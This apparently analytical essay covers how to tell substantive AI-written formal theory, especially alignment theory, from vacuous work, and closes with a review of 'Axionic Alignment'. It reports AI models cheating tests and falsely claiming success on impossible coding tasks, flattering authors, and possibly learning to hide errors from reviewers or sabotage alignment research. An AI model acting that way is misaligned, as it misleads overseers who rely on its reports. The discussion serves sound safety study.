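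Some evidence suggests that the six measures also track quality. Oh and colleagues applied them to submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found that the estimated probability that a paper was AI-generated fell as review scores rose, from 26% for papers scoring 2 to 12% for papers scoring 9. The measures also separated rejected papers from accepted ones better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025, including years when people wrote essentially all the submissions. But these results only show that the measures agree with ordinary reviewers, who may themselves miss an empty theorem.

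The signs are easy to remove without improving the paper. When Oh and colleagues gave a model the definitions and told it where the problems were, it deleted one repeated sentence along with four citations. To fix missing cross-references, it filled a conclusion with pointers to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which supported no particular claim. Authors who revise with these scores in mind may move their errors to places the scores don't cover. A second version of the system, which checked each change against the experiment's records, kept the citations and added only one useful reference. A purely theoretical paper may not have records to check against.

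A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is a more conclusive sign, because anyone can confirm that the paper is missing, and citing it shows that nobody checked the reference. Such references are rare, so searching for them would leave nearly every paper unflagged. Oppenheim found no problems with the references in Hsu's paper.

### Experts who already knew the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table differs from the data a model is used to. Each agent had one question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a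 leading conference. These reviewers had the unusual advantage of having already worked on the same question.

Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the agent had made its experimental choices after seeing the results. He also objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. Viet Nguyen's main objection to the other paper was that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal exists. He called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers found the writing dense and hard to follow.

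These were experimental papers, but two of the objections apply equally to theory. A circular measure assumes part of what it is supposed to show, and Nguyen's "huge leap" is an informal reading that exceeds the result. The evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the failures are less likely to be peculiar to one model.

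AI reviewers had found many of the same problems before Africa and Nguyen did. One objection in the final AI review of Nguyen's paper was that testing six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish that no useful signal existed, and Nguyen's own objection was nearly the same. But the AI reviews listed such problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, usually adding caveats instead of changing the research.

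It isn't clear how far to trust the verdicts of those AI reviews. The agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Both papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper to test whether the self-reviews showed good judgment or would have rejected anything. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

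Ordinary conference review would have been a weaker test. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Because decisions are this inconsistent, developers can get an AI-written paper accepted by submitting enough of them. If each of 20 weak papers has a 10% chance, the probability that at least one is accepted is about 88%, and the developers don't have to disclose the rejections.

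In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through more than 110 drafts of a paper. He too found expert knowledge essential for judging its accuracy. His account and Oppenheim's both fit the finding about neuroscientists. Knowledge of the particular problem seems to help a reader, and general experience of reading papers is a poor substitute for it.

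### Problems with a definite answer

AI is now very accurate on problems with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of less than $3.

Human experts' reference answers to such problems can be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, on which the grader had rejected a model's answer. It traced 86 of the rejections to errors in the test, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. In another expert-written test, on condensed matter physics, 30 of the 50 questions had errors.

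These results are strong evidence that AI can do difficult calculations, so referees should use it to check a paper's calculations. But every problem in *TheoPhysEval* already posed a precise question. A reviewer of theory must also ask whether the calculation answers the question in the paper's title. Oppenheim accepted Hsu's results for the three theories but disputed what they showed. *TheoPhysEval* discusses why agents that solve such problems so well haven't yet led breakthroughs in theoretical physics.

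Recent models still have trouble with less definite judgments. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, tested on tasks from the group's own work, preferred their own output to better human work. An author who asks the same model to write a theory and then assess it should therefore expect the assessment to be biased in the theory's favour, although the self-reviews that Kirgis and colleagues collected were harsh. *BadScientist* found in 2025 that fabricated papers can also get past AI reviewers.

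### Which signs have support

Of the signs readers commonly use, fabricated references have the clearest support, as evidence of carelessness. Missing cross-references are good evidence that an AI wrote the paper, at least for the systems Oh and colleagues tested, but weaker evidence of low quality. An objection from someone who has worked on the same question deserves the most weight, though this is based on a few cases, not a controlled experiment.

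There is little evidence that an AI reviewer's praise indicates substance, and its rejections are not much more informative until someone shows that it also accepts good papers. Its specific objections are more useful because a reader can check them. For example, if a model objects that the failure of six statistics doesn't prove a seventh would fail, the objection is correct even if the model is an unreliable reviewer.

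These studies didn't test many of the other signs people use to spot empty theory, including SocArXiv's warning about "fanciful equations" and LessWrong moderators' suspicion of talk of emergence and recursion. Such signs may well work, since moderators see many submissions. But moderators rarely find out whether a theory they rejected had substance, so they have little chance to discover their mistakes. Eriksson's meaningless equation raised the ratings, which is some evidence against the opposite belief that a theory with a lot of mathematics is probably serious.

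None of these studies had people sort substantive formal theories from vacuous ones. The closest is the comparison of AI judges in *Beyond LLM Judge*, where 28 of the 178 formal statements that GPT-5.5 accepted were wrong, but some of those were mistranslated rather than vacuous. A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take 40 sound theorems, give half of them an extra assumption that contradicts one stated several pages earlier, and confirm each contradiction in Lean. They could then ask referees and AI models which theorems are vacuous, and count how many they get right.

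## Whether more capable AI makes the problem smaller

The result of such an experiment would apply only to the models tested, and it might be out of date within a year because AI is improving so fast. A model that can prove hard theorems might also recognize when a theorem is empty, which would make the problem temporary. Some alignment researchers instead expect better models to produce empty formalism that is harder to detect.

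### Proofs that became more convincing

Abram Demski complained in February 2025 that AI-written proofs assume their conclusion. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, he named Claude 3.5 as the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while. OpenAI's o1 seemed better mainly in that he took longer to find the holes, and he hadn't yet tried o3. He often didn't bother to read the answers.

The kind of error puzzled him. The models reached the conclusion he had asked for by a clever argument that didn't work. He would have expected a model that could discuss established mathematics fluently to write a series of valid steps and get stuck before the end. When an argument couldn't be both convincing and correct, the models seemed to produce a convincing one.

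A commenter objected that "AI that produces slop" is almost a synonym for "AI that doesn't work very well". An AI whose ideas only sound good would also fail at building better AI, so by the time AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, it should have stopped producing slop.

Demski replied that it depends on how soon somebody can check the work. If a model suggests a faster way to train AI, engineers can try it and drop it if it fails, but they would keep a suggestion that works at first and causes trouble a year later. He had watched a developer call a new programming tool magic after a few simple examples, then lose enthusiasm over the next few hours. He expected later tools to impress people for days or weeks without fixing the underlying weakness. An AI could then be strong on work that gets quick feedback and much weaker on work just outside that range, and its users and the AI itself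 might not notice the drop.

AI-generated proofs have improved greatly since then. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a "phase transition" in AI reasoning over the eight or nine months before November 2026. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao cites an independent test called First Proof. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions had never been posted online, and expert referees graded the answers of four AI systems available in May. For seven of the problems, at least one system's answer was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

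Demski had also suggested a remedy in a footnote, which was to ask the model for a machine-checkable proof and count it as a failure if it couldn't write one. AI systems have since written such proofs for some of the hardest problems in mathematics, so his complaint no longer describes what the best models can do when given a precise statement to prove.

The preference for convincing answers lasted longer. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that developers published in spring 2026 for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, and both models have successors. But a model can't both look successful and be honest on an impossible task, which is the conflict Demski described.

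### Why the remaining errors could be harder to find

People can train an AI to do a fuzzy task if they can judge the results reliably. For example, they recognise buses in pictures, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes a picture show a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. An AI trained on their approval would have learned to write papers about the aether that they found convincing.

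One argument is that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a compelling safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that training selects for approval.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 short theories about household robots. Of these, 600 are sound, 300 contain an error that the reviewer always catches, such as a wrong sign, and 100 contain an error that she never catches, such as a safety condition that every robot satisfies. Developers then train the AI on her verdicts until she approves everything it writes.

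| | Sound | With an error she catches | With an error she misses | Faulty share of approved theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 | 300 | 100 | 14% |
| After training, if the AI just writes more of what she already approved | 857 | 0 | 143 | 14% |
| After training, if the AI also learns to hide errors | 700 | 0 | 300 | 30% |

If the AI writes more of what the reviewer approved before, it makes fewer errors, and an approved theory is as reliable as before. But the reviewer now finds no mistakes, so she may conclude that there are none and read less carefully. The result is worse if hiding a mistake is easier for the AI than removing it. In the last row, training made 100 of the 300 visibly faulty theories sound and turned the other 200 into theories with hidden faults. Total errors still fell from 400 to 300, but the share of faulty theories among those she approved doubled.

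AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that builds a test for scheming and names the file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

Several pieces of AI research can also fail for the same reason. In another of their examples, an AI produces ten papers that each give some evidence that its successor isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same framework for understanding how AI agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% beforehand and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if, after reading all ten, there is still a 10% chance that the framework is wrong and the papers are uninformative, the chance of scheming is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. Human researchers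 share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their training and blind spots.

Reviewers who have to get through many papers quickly will miss more errors, and they will have more possible connections between papers to track. Eventually the arguments may rely on concepts that no person can understand.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Michelson and Morley's 1887 measurements, for example, helped to discredit the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

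This argument describes what could happen but doesn't establish how often it does. It also applies to some parts of formal theory more than others. Training an AI against a proof checker removes invalid steps, so hidden errors would tend to collect in the definitions and the informal reading, which still depend on a person's approval.

### Automating the checkable work first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some research, they only need to see whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a test. In what he calls normal science, they can run experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue. These categories don't depend on how deep the ideas are. Relativity was a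 great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Formal alignment theory is partly normal science and partly conceptual research. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science, but he lists Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical induction as an example of conceptual research. That work fits both categories because a mathematician can check the proof that a logical inductor exists, but no proof can establish that resisting efficient traders is the right standard for a reasoner.

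Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable research first, then using it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to recover them with the model's help. They could test several methods, such as having two AIs debate each claim, to see which ones lead the physicists to the right results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find the ones they had missed. Because the experimenters know the right answers, they can measure how well each method works before relying on it for research that nobody can check. AI researchers could run a huge number of these experiments, since most of them need only computers.

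He also expects companies to work on the problem for their own reasons, because an AI that flatters its users with bad research is no use for curing cancer either. This is less comforting if companies solve the problem late, when their systems are already dangerous.

Carlsmith doubts that such methods can be stretched indefinitely. A huge team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't judge a new result in string theory, even if somebody divided it into small tasks and let them hear AIs debate it. But his plan only requires people to recognise research as good as that of the best human experts, which is easier than judging a superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI able to do such research safely won't require major conceptual advances first. He accepts that it might, and warns that AIs might sabotage the work or that time might run out.

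Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in plans like this. Methods that divide a hard question into easier ones usually leave some that still need judgment, such as how much an experiment on a weak model shows about a strong one. They also lack a good way to combine answers that might all be wrong for the same reason, as in the example of the ten papers. Training on easier tasks has a similar limit. If an AI learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, what it learns about honesty can be no better than the tests.

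Yet they propose experiments similar to Carlsmith's. Both want to find out whether AI can help non-experts reach conclusions that experts have already verified, and to test AI on research finished after its training data ends. The two sides mostly disagree about how likely these experiments are to succeed in time.

### Solving problems that people had already chosen

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If cables between three houses would cost 1, 2 and 3, the minimum spanning tree is the first two. An earlier algorithm had an average running time proportional to the number of possible links, but it relied on random choices. The best proven time without random choices was slightly longer. The new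 algorithm runs in time proportional to the number of possible links and makes no random choices.

Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that AI had generated the main ideas with minimal human intellectual input, and that their part was to verify, simplify and clarify. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), an AI-assisted paper on a related problem, cited the result the same month.

The algorithm is good evidence that AI can supply new ideas as well as carry out long calculations. But people had decades earlier defined what a spanning tree is, how to calculate its total weight and what counts as a step of computation, so nobody had to argue about whether an answer was relevant. An algorithm that does nothing fails immediately, because it leaves the houses unconnected. Someone who asks a model for a theory of honest AI has defined almost none of the equivalent terms.

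Solving a problem also doesn't mean that anyone understands the solution. OpenAI recently proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, says that his wife, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent several weeks doing little except trying to understand the proof. She worked with GPT-6 Astra and other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. AI can help people understand its proofs, but even with that help, leading experts needed weeks to understand this one.

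Tao sees proof as the start of a longer process in which somebody verifies and explains the proof, other mathematicians absorb it, and it eventually becomes part of the textbooks. AI has greatly sped up finding and checking proofs, so he expects them to pile up at the later stages. A database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-written submissions. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check them, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to check them themselves.

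He also thinks a proof can be written too smoothly. Human authors often leave signs that they found a step difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. A model may present hard and routine steps as if they were equally easy. In an alignment paper, the step that needs the most attention is often the one that introduces a decisive assumption.

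In September, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration that Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas that others could study and develop. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground" for such ideas.

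In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the article's objections won't age well. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is more than any one of them can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI's work might take a whole community, and he doesn't think that is necessarily a flaw.

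Nguyen may well be right about pure mathematics, where a theorem is true whether or not anyone understands its proof. But to use a theorem about safe robots, alignment theorists need to understand what it assumes and judge whether a real robot meets those assumptions.

### Whether skill at proving carries over to definitions

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether an AI that gets better at proving given statements also gets better at choosing definitions worth proving things about. If it does, better models should produce less empty theory; otherwise, they will produce correct proofs about badly chosen concepts.

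*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) contrasts two mathematicians of the early 19th century. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula, like the one for quadratic equations, solves every equation of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois introduced a new concept, the group of symmetries among an equation's solutions, which determines whether a particular equation can be solved by such a formula. For example, x⁵ − 2 = 0 can, but x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 can't. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, but Galois's concept transformed algebra. An AI with Abel's skill alone could settle a great many questions without finding a concept like Galois's.

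There are good reasons to expect some carry-over from proving theorems to finding good concepts and questions. Demski noted that people invent new concepts while proving new theorems, and a model that proves something hard must often do the same. Failed attempts can also lead to discoveries. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those, and so on. He didn't find a proof, but he noticed that the differences of nth powers always end in a constant, n!, which is 6 for cubes. An AI that explores in this way might also come across good questions nobody had asked it.

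A concept invented during a proof can be tested by whether it helps to reach the conclusion. In alignment theory, however, the definition of "honest" or "safe" determines what the conclusion means, so reaching the conclusion can't show that the definition was good. One commenter under Demski's post made this distinction. They thought AIs could become extremely good at proving theorems and perhaps at formalizing conjectures, but were much more pessimistic about AIs finding good formal ways to represent ideas.

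The available evidence is indirect. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compares public accounts of AI research on 11 problems with human writing about the same problems. The AI accounts put more emphasis on resolving the problem itself and on connecting ideas from different fields. New concepts often arise from connecting fields, so this doesn't count only against AI. But the comparison covers what people and companies chose to publish, so it can't show what the models would do if asked for a definition. Tao's essay doesn't settle the matter either, because he treats building new theories as a separate activity that needs its own analysis.

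A good test of a model would use a concept that specialists still can't define, such as honesty, which UK AISI lists as lacking a useful formal definition. Asking the model to reinvent Galois's groups or logical induction would prove nothing, because it has read about both. The specialists would first agree on how to classify 40 cases, which they would keep secret. The cases might include a robot that hides a broken vase and a robot that doesn't mention the vase because its owner already knows. The model would then submit a single definition, and someone who hadn't seen the specialists' verdicts would apply it. If the definition classified at least 36 of the 40 cases correctly, luck would be a poor explanation, since coin tosses would do that well about once in ten million attempts. The result would be stronger if the definition also led to a theorem that settled a case the specialists had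 disputed.

One such success would show that an AI can choose a good definition, but not that its skill at proving was the cause. Comparing newer models with older ones wouldn't show this either, because newer models tend to improve at many things at once. Researchers could instead take two copies of one model, train one further only on proving given statements, and ask both to define a hundred unsettled concepts. Suppose the extra training raised the share of research problems the model could solve from 30% to 80%. If the number of successful definitions also rose from 5 to 25, that would strongly support the optimists. If it stayed at 5, developers would have to find another way to teach models to choose definitions, and would again need someone who could tell a good definition from a bad one.

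## How reviewers and research programmes can test a framework

People have to judge definitions until a model can reliably tell good ones from bad ones, and most submissions will get only a few minutes of anyone's time. Reviewers should therefore start with the quickest checks and continue only while a theory passes them. The steps in this table take from a few minutes to several days.

| Step | Emptiness it exposes | What it can miss | What supports it |
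|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the claim without notation | Undefined terms, or a conclusion hidden among the assumptions | Assumptions that contradict each other | Argument only |
| Try an idle or obviously bad system | Conditions that every system meets | Badly chosen conditions that still sort cases | Known cases, such as AIXI's Pareto optimality |
| Exhibit one system that meets every assumption | Assumptions that nothing can meet | Assumptions that no real AI meets | Known cases and audits of Lean statements |
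| Remove each assumption in turn | A conclusion that depends on one unchecked premise | Premises nobody wrote down | Known cases, such as the power-seeking theorems |
| Ask a model to derive the opposite | Fluent prose in place of an argument | Errors that both derivations share | Experiments on models, but none on the step itself |
| Ask what result would count against the theory | Theories that fit any result | Predictions that everyone would have made | Mostly argument |
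| Fix the formal statement before anyone proves it | Statements that change to suit the proof | Faithful statements of bad definitions | Two completed projects |

Restating a claim in plain words helps because the writer has to replace every symbol with something concrete. The invented stability theorem becomes "if overseers correct every kind of bad decision, few bad decisions remain". Most people will then ask about the decisions overseers can't see. But the contradictory theorem about the Fresnel integrals passed a check that translated it back into English, so a sensible-sounding restatement doesn't prove that the assumptions are consistent.

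Describing a system that meets a theorem's assumptions proves that they can all hold at once, but the system may have nothing to do with AI. A leaking bathtub, for example, meets every assumption of the stability theorem. Reviewers should therefore ask for an AI system that somebody might deploy.

### A second opinion from a fresh model

Authors can run one check before anyone else sees their work. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, eggsyntax recommends opening an account with no memory of earlier conversations, attaching the document and pasting in a prepared prompt. The prompt requests a short summary, then an assessment of whether the project is valid and novel and whether its mathematics is correct. It also includes a reminder that some people do interesting research with language models while others only believe they do, and has the model judge which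 is true of this project. It leaves out that the user wrote the document, because models tend to reassure authors.

Authors should decide how much weight to give the new model's answer before they read it. If the answer criticizes the framework, they shouldn't take it back to the chatbot that helped them, because its reply would probably persuade them to dismiss the criticism. A long conversation with the new model carries the same risk once their messages reveal what they want.

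Readers who tried the prompt got mixed results. One submitted a self-described "crank-flavored" draft claiming that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the author's opinion of it. eggsyntax had already found Gemini too flattering and planned to stop recommending it. Another reader had GPT-5 Pro compare about 200 kilobytes of what he called AI slop with several other texts, including well-known human-written essays, and it ranked the slop first. A different prompt got the slop classified as crank work.

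These anecdotes are about models that are now more than a year old, but they suggest that the verdict depends heavily on the model and the wording. Narrower questions are safer. One commenter recommended asking for earlier work on the same idea instead of asking whether the idea is new, since models readily call ideas new but seldom report that a search found nothing.

### Asking for the opposite conclusion

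Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, spent four hours improving a blog post with a language model and found the result convincing. According to the newsletter post *i love to be right*, he then asked the model to argue the opposite, and it convinced him of that instead.

*BrokenMath* (2025) studied this tendency by asking models to prove false mathematical statements, which they often tried to do. To find out whether the models believed the statements, the researchers also asked them to prove the opposite, which was true. Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, tried to do so in 97.7% of cases, and the rest were misunderstandings. So a model's willingness to argue for a claim is no evidence that the claim is right. Reviewers can test how far their own model does this by asking it to prove a few mathematical statements they know to be false. In its version of this test, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026)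 gives a model no points if it treats the false statement as true and two if it says plainly that the statement is wrong.

A model can argue for almost anything, so an opposite derivation from one means little by itself. Reviewers learn more by comparing the two derivations and looking for the step where one fails. A derivation of the opposite of Pythagoras's theorem must contain a false step that a reader can point to. But one essay might argue that a robot is safe when its household harmony is high, and another that too much harmony makes the robot complacent. Nobody can tell which essay is mistaken, because neither has a rule for measuring harmony.

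A capable model might hide a false step in an argument for the opposite conclusion so well that the reviewer rejects a sound theory. A proof checker such as Lean removes this danger for the formal part, because it accepts proofs of a theorem and its negation from the same assumptions only if those assumptions contradict each other.

### Fixing the statement before the proof

A good formal statement can lose its intended meaning while a model tries to prove it, because changing a definition may be easier than finding a proof. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026) describes Trellis, a system that prevents this when language models translate a finished mathematical paper into Lean. In Pegden's early experiments, one unfaithful definition buried in the code often undermined every theorem supposedly taken from the paper.

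Trellis has agents write the formal statements first. A conventional program then works out which definitions affect the meaning of the main theorems and presents them to a person for approval. Once they are approved, the agents can start on the proofs, and any definition that later changes needs approval again. In one run on a new paper about Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that must appear in any large enough network, the finished project had 156 definitions and results. The meaning of its five main theorems depended on only four of the definitions, so a person had nine short items to check, while the agents wrote 12,854 lines of Lean in about two days.

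Pegden also saw agents do work that was correct but pointless. In one experiment, the agents spent about 150 rounds renaming and repackaging an unproved hypothesis until the file ran to thousands of lines. To stop this, Trellis has a separate agent check whether each new step matches something in the original argument and adds detail to it. In the run on Ramsey numbers, this check rejected 7 of 134 submissions.

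Two completed projects show that the method works on rigorous papers, but a person can still approve a bad definition. If an alignment theorist freezes the definition "the monitor flags every harmful act", no agent will quietly redefine "harmful", but Trellis has no way to check whether the definition should also limit false alarms.

### A review of Axionic Alignment

*Against Vibe Alignment* criticises Axionic Alignment, a theory about AI agents that can rewrite themselves. The theory is a fair subject for a review because its author discloses ChatGPT's part in the work and promises to name what would refute it. *Alignment Is a Domain Constraint* (2025) argues that if an agent assigns a value to every possible future, a large enough reward can lead it to give up its own integrity. It concludes that some futures should have no value at all, not even a very low one.

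Those are the futures in which the agent has lost its "Sovereign Kernel". An agent keeps its kernel if no irreversible change to itself can bypass its evaluation, its later versions are still the same agent, and it keeps the standards it uses to interpret meanings.

McFadzean (2025) gives the formal version in *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel*, which lists ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. A reader's study notes on the series, *Axionic Papers*, summarise the mathematics. Let s be the agent's current state and m a change it could make to itself. K(m(s)) is 1 if the kernel survives the change and 0 if it doesn't. The function E(s, m) scores the change only if K(m(s)) = 1, and the agent picks the change with the highest score. The Reflective Stability Theorem is that such an agent never chooses to destroy its kernel. The proof is that the agent chooses only among changes that have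 a score, and a change that destroys the kernel has none.

Without notation, the theorem is that an agent which considers only permitted changes never chooses a forbidden one. For the trivial-case test, let K mean "the robot is painted blue". The same proof shows that a robot which considers only changes that leave it blue never chooses to become red. The proof uses no fact about agency or meaning. Once the definitions are written out, the assumption and the conclusion are the same statement, so the theorem is vacuous.

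*Alignment Is a Domain Constraint* accepts this. It calls the theorem "deliberately trivial" and compares it to a slogan from computer science, "Well-typed programs do not go wrong." But that slogan summarises a result that needed its own proof. A type checker reads a program before it runs and rejects it if, for instance, it might try to multiply a word by a number. In 1978 Robin Milner proved, for a small programming language, that programs which pass such a check never make this kind of error when they run. The equivalent here would be a procedure that examines a proposed change, with a proof that the kernel survives every change it approves. McFadzean's paper also places the real difficulty there, so critics and supporters can agree on what is missing.

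A robot that wants to flood the house also passes, as does one that never changes itself. The framework's texts accept both results. They describe integrity as a precondition for ethics, not a substitute for it, and they rank an agent that can't improve above one that loses its kernel.

A system that meets the theorem's assumptions is easy to construct. Suppose a cleaning robot can start with the kitchen (score 0.8), change nothing (0.5) or delete its own checker (no score). It starts with the kitchen. This example shows that the assumptions are consistent, but not whether the robot has a Sovereign Kernel. The paper allows radical changes of outlook as long as the criteria for judging interpretations survive. Two reviewers could disagree about whether those criteria survive an update that changes the robot's idea of "clean" from "no visible dirt" to "no bacteria". A usable rule would have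 to come from the later papers in the series on the kernel's formal properties.

Removing assumptions one at a time shows which ones matter. The *Axionic Agency FAQ* makes all the framework's claims conditional on several philosophical positions, including the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The theorem's proof works without many worlds, but it fails without the restriction on scores, because the robot would delete the checker if doing so scored 0.9.

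In practice, the decisive assumption is that the checker never approves a harmful change. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving each one, independently, the chance that it approves at least one of 1,000 harmful proposals is about 63%. McFadzean's paper calls such errors catastrophic and accepts that the checker will have to reject some harmless changes to avoid them.

### The framework's larger claims

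*Alignment Is a Domain Constraint* also claims that any agent which can safely modify itself "must do so under domain restrictions of this kind". This would be a substantive result, but there is a simple counterexample. Suppose the robot scores permitted changes between 0 and 1, and gives every forbidden change a score of −1 instead of no score. It makes the same choices as before, as long as changing nothing is always permitted. No reward can make it choose a forbidden change, because forbidden changes always score −1. An agent that values every option can therefore be just as stable as one that leaves some without a value.

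If a defender counts the second robot as having a restriction "of this kind", the claim is only that an agent which safely modifies itself doesn't choose to destroy its kernel, which is close to what "safely" means here. A defender could instead say that the robots differ in structure, and *Axions as a Type of Agency* (2025) says that two systems can behave identically although only one is an "Axion", the framework's name for an agent with the right restriction. In that case, the restriction isn't necessary for safe behaviour.

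*The Reflective Stability Theorem* (2025), posted two days earlier, goes further, arguing that an agent can't coherently choose to destroy its kernel because it would need the kernel to make that choice. One can argue the opposite just as fluently. An agent that can imagine many futures can imagine one without itself, compare it with the others and prefer it. It needs the kernel while deciding, and loses it only afterwards. Comparing the two arguments exposes a gap in the post, which never shows that an agent must still have its kernel in a future to evaluate that future now.

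The same post claims that a purely selfish agent is incoherent, because it counts itself as an author of futures while denying that similar agents are authors too. But a selfish agent can admit that the others are authors and not care, just as a chess player knows that the opponent has plans and still tries to ruin them.

The post concludes from these arguments that self-modification isn't dangerous and that an aligned AI stays aligned "through its own logic". *Alignment Is a Domain Constraint* states that it does not promise to make agents safe for people. But *Sequence 12* (2026), a later summary, again presents alignment as emerging from reflective agency, so a reader who knows only the summary will expect far more than the theorem proves.

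The theory's record on stating what would count against it is mixed. *Against Vibe Alignment* asks for designs that, if coherent, would refute the framework's claims. This is a good rule, but a summary of the post doesn't explain how to apply it. Without a criterion for "coherent", a defender can reject any example, including the robot with the −1 scores. *Red Team Challenges* (2025) records objections raised with Gemini and says that each resolution shows why the framework holds. These resolutions would be stronger evidence for the framework if the same process had ever turned up an objection that it couldn't answer.

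Experiments can also test a framework. McFadzean (2026), in *VIII.6 — Necessary Conditions for Non-Reducible Agency*, reports preregistered tests on a prototype agent that uses a language model. Each test removed one component: the record of how the agent derived its rules, the meaningful names in its prompt, its ability to record new precedents, or its memory of precedents between episodes. The agent "collapsed" in all five runs of every test. The team took some care with the design. An earlier version would have disabled a channel that the agent never used, so the team connected the channel before testing its removal.

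Some of these results could hardly have come out differently. The paper counts an agent as reducible if it is equivalent to a fixed policy, and an agent that can't revise its commitments is nearly that by definition. The test with coded names could more easily have turned out differently, because a stronger language model might have coped with the codes. All four removals produced the same result. Removing a component that should make no difference would have tested whether the measure can produce a different one. The paper's informal theorem stays within the results because it covers only the prototype's own architecture. But the study notes on the paper extend it to any architecture that lacks one of these components, which experiments on a single prototype can't support.

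The framework may still produce substantive results, such as a proof that some checker is safe for even a very small programming language, or a definition of the kernel that two people working independently would apply in the same way.

### Why one test isn't enough

A theory that passes a good test can still be unlikely to have substance, because empty submissions are much more common. Suppose one submission in 200 is substantive, and that 90% of substantive submissions and 5% of empty ones pass the test. Out of 200 submissions, an average of 0.9 substantive and 9.95 empty ones will pass. A theory that passes therefore has a 0.9/(0.9 + 9.95) chance of being substantive, or about 8%.

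Passing a second test with the same error rates raises this to about 62% if the tests are independent, meaning that an empty theory that passed the first is no more likely than other empty theories to pass the second. If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, the second pass raises the probability much less.

| Share of empty theories fooling the first test that also fool the second | Chance that a theory passing both is substantive |
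|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 62% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 50% | 14% |

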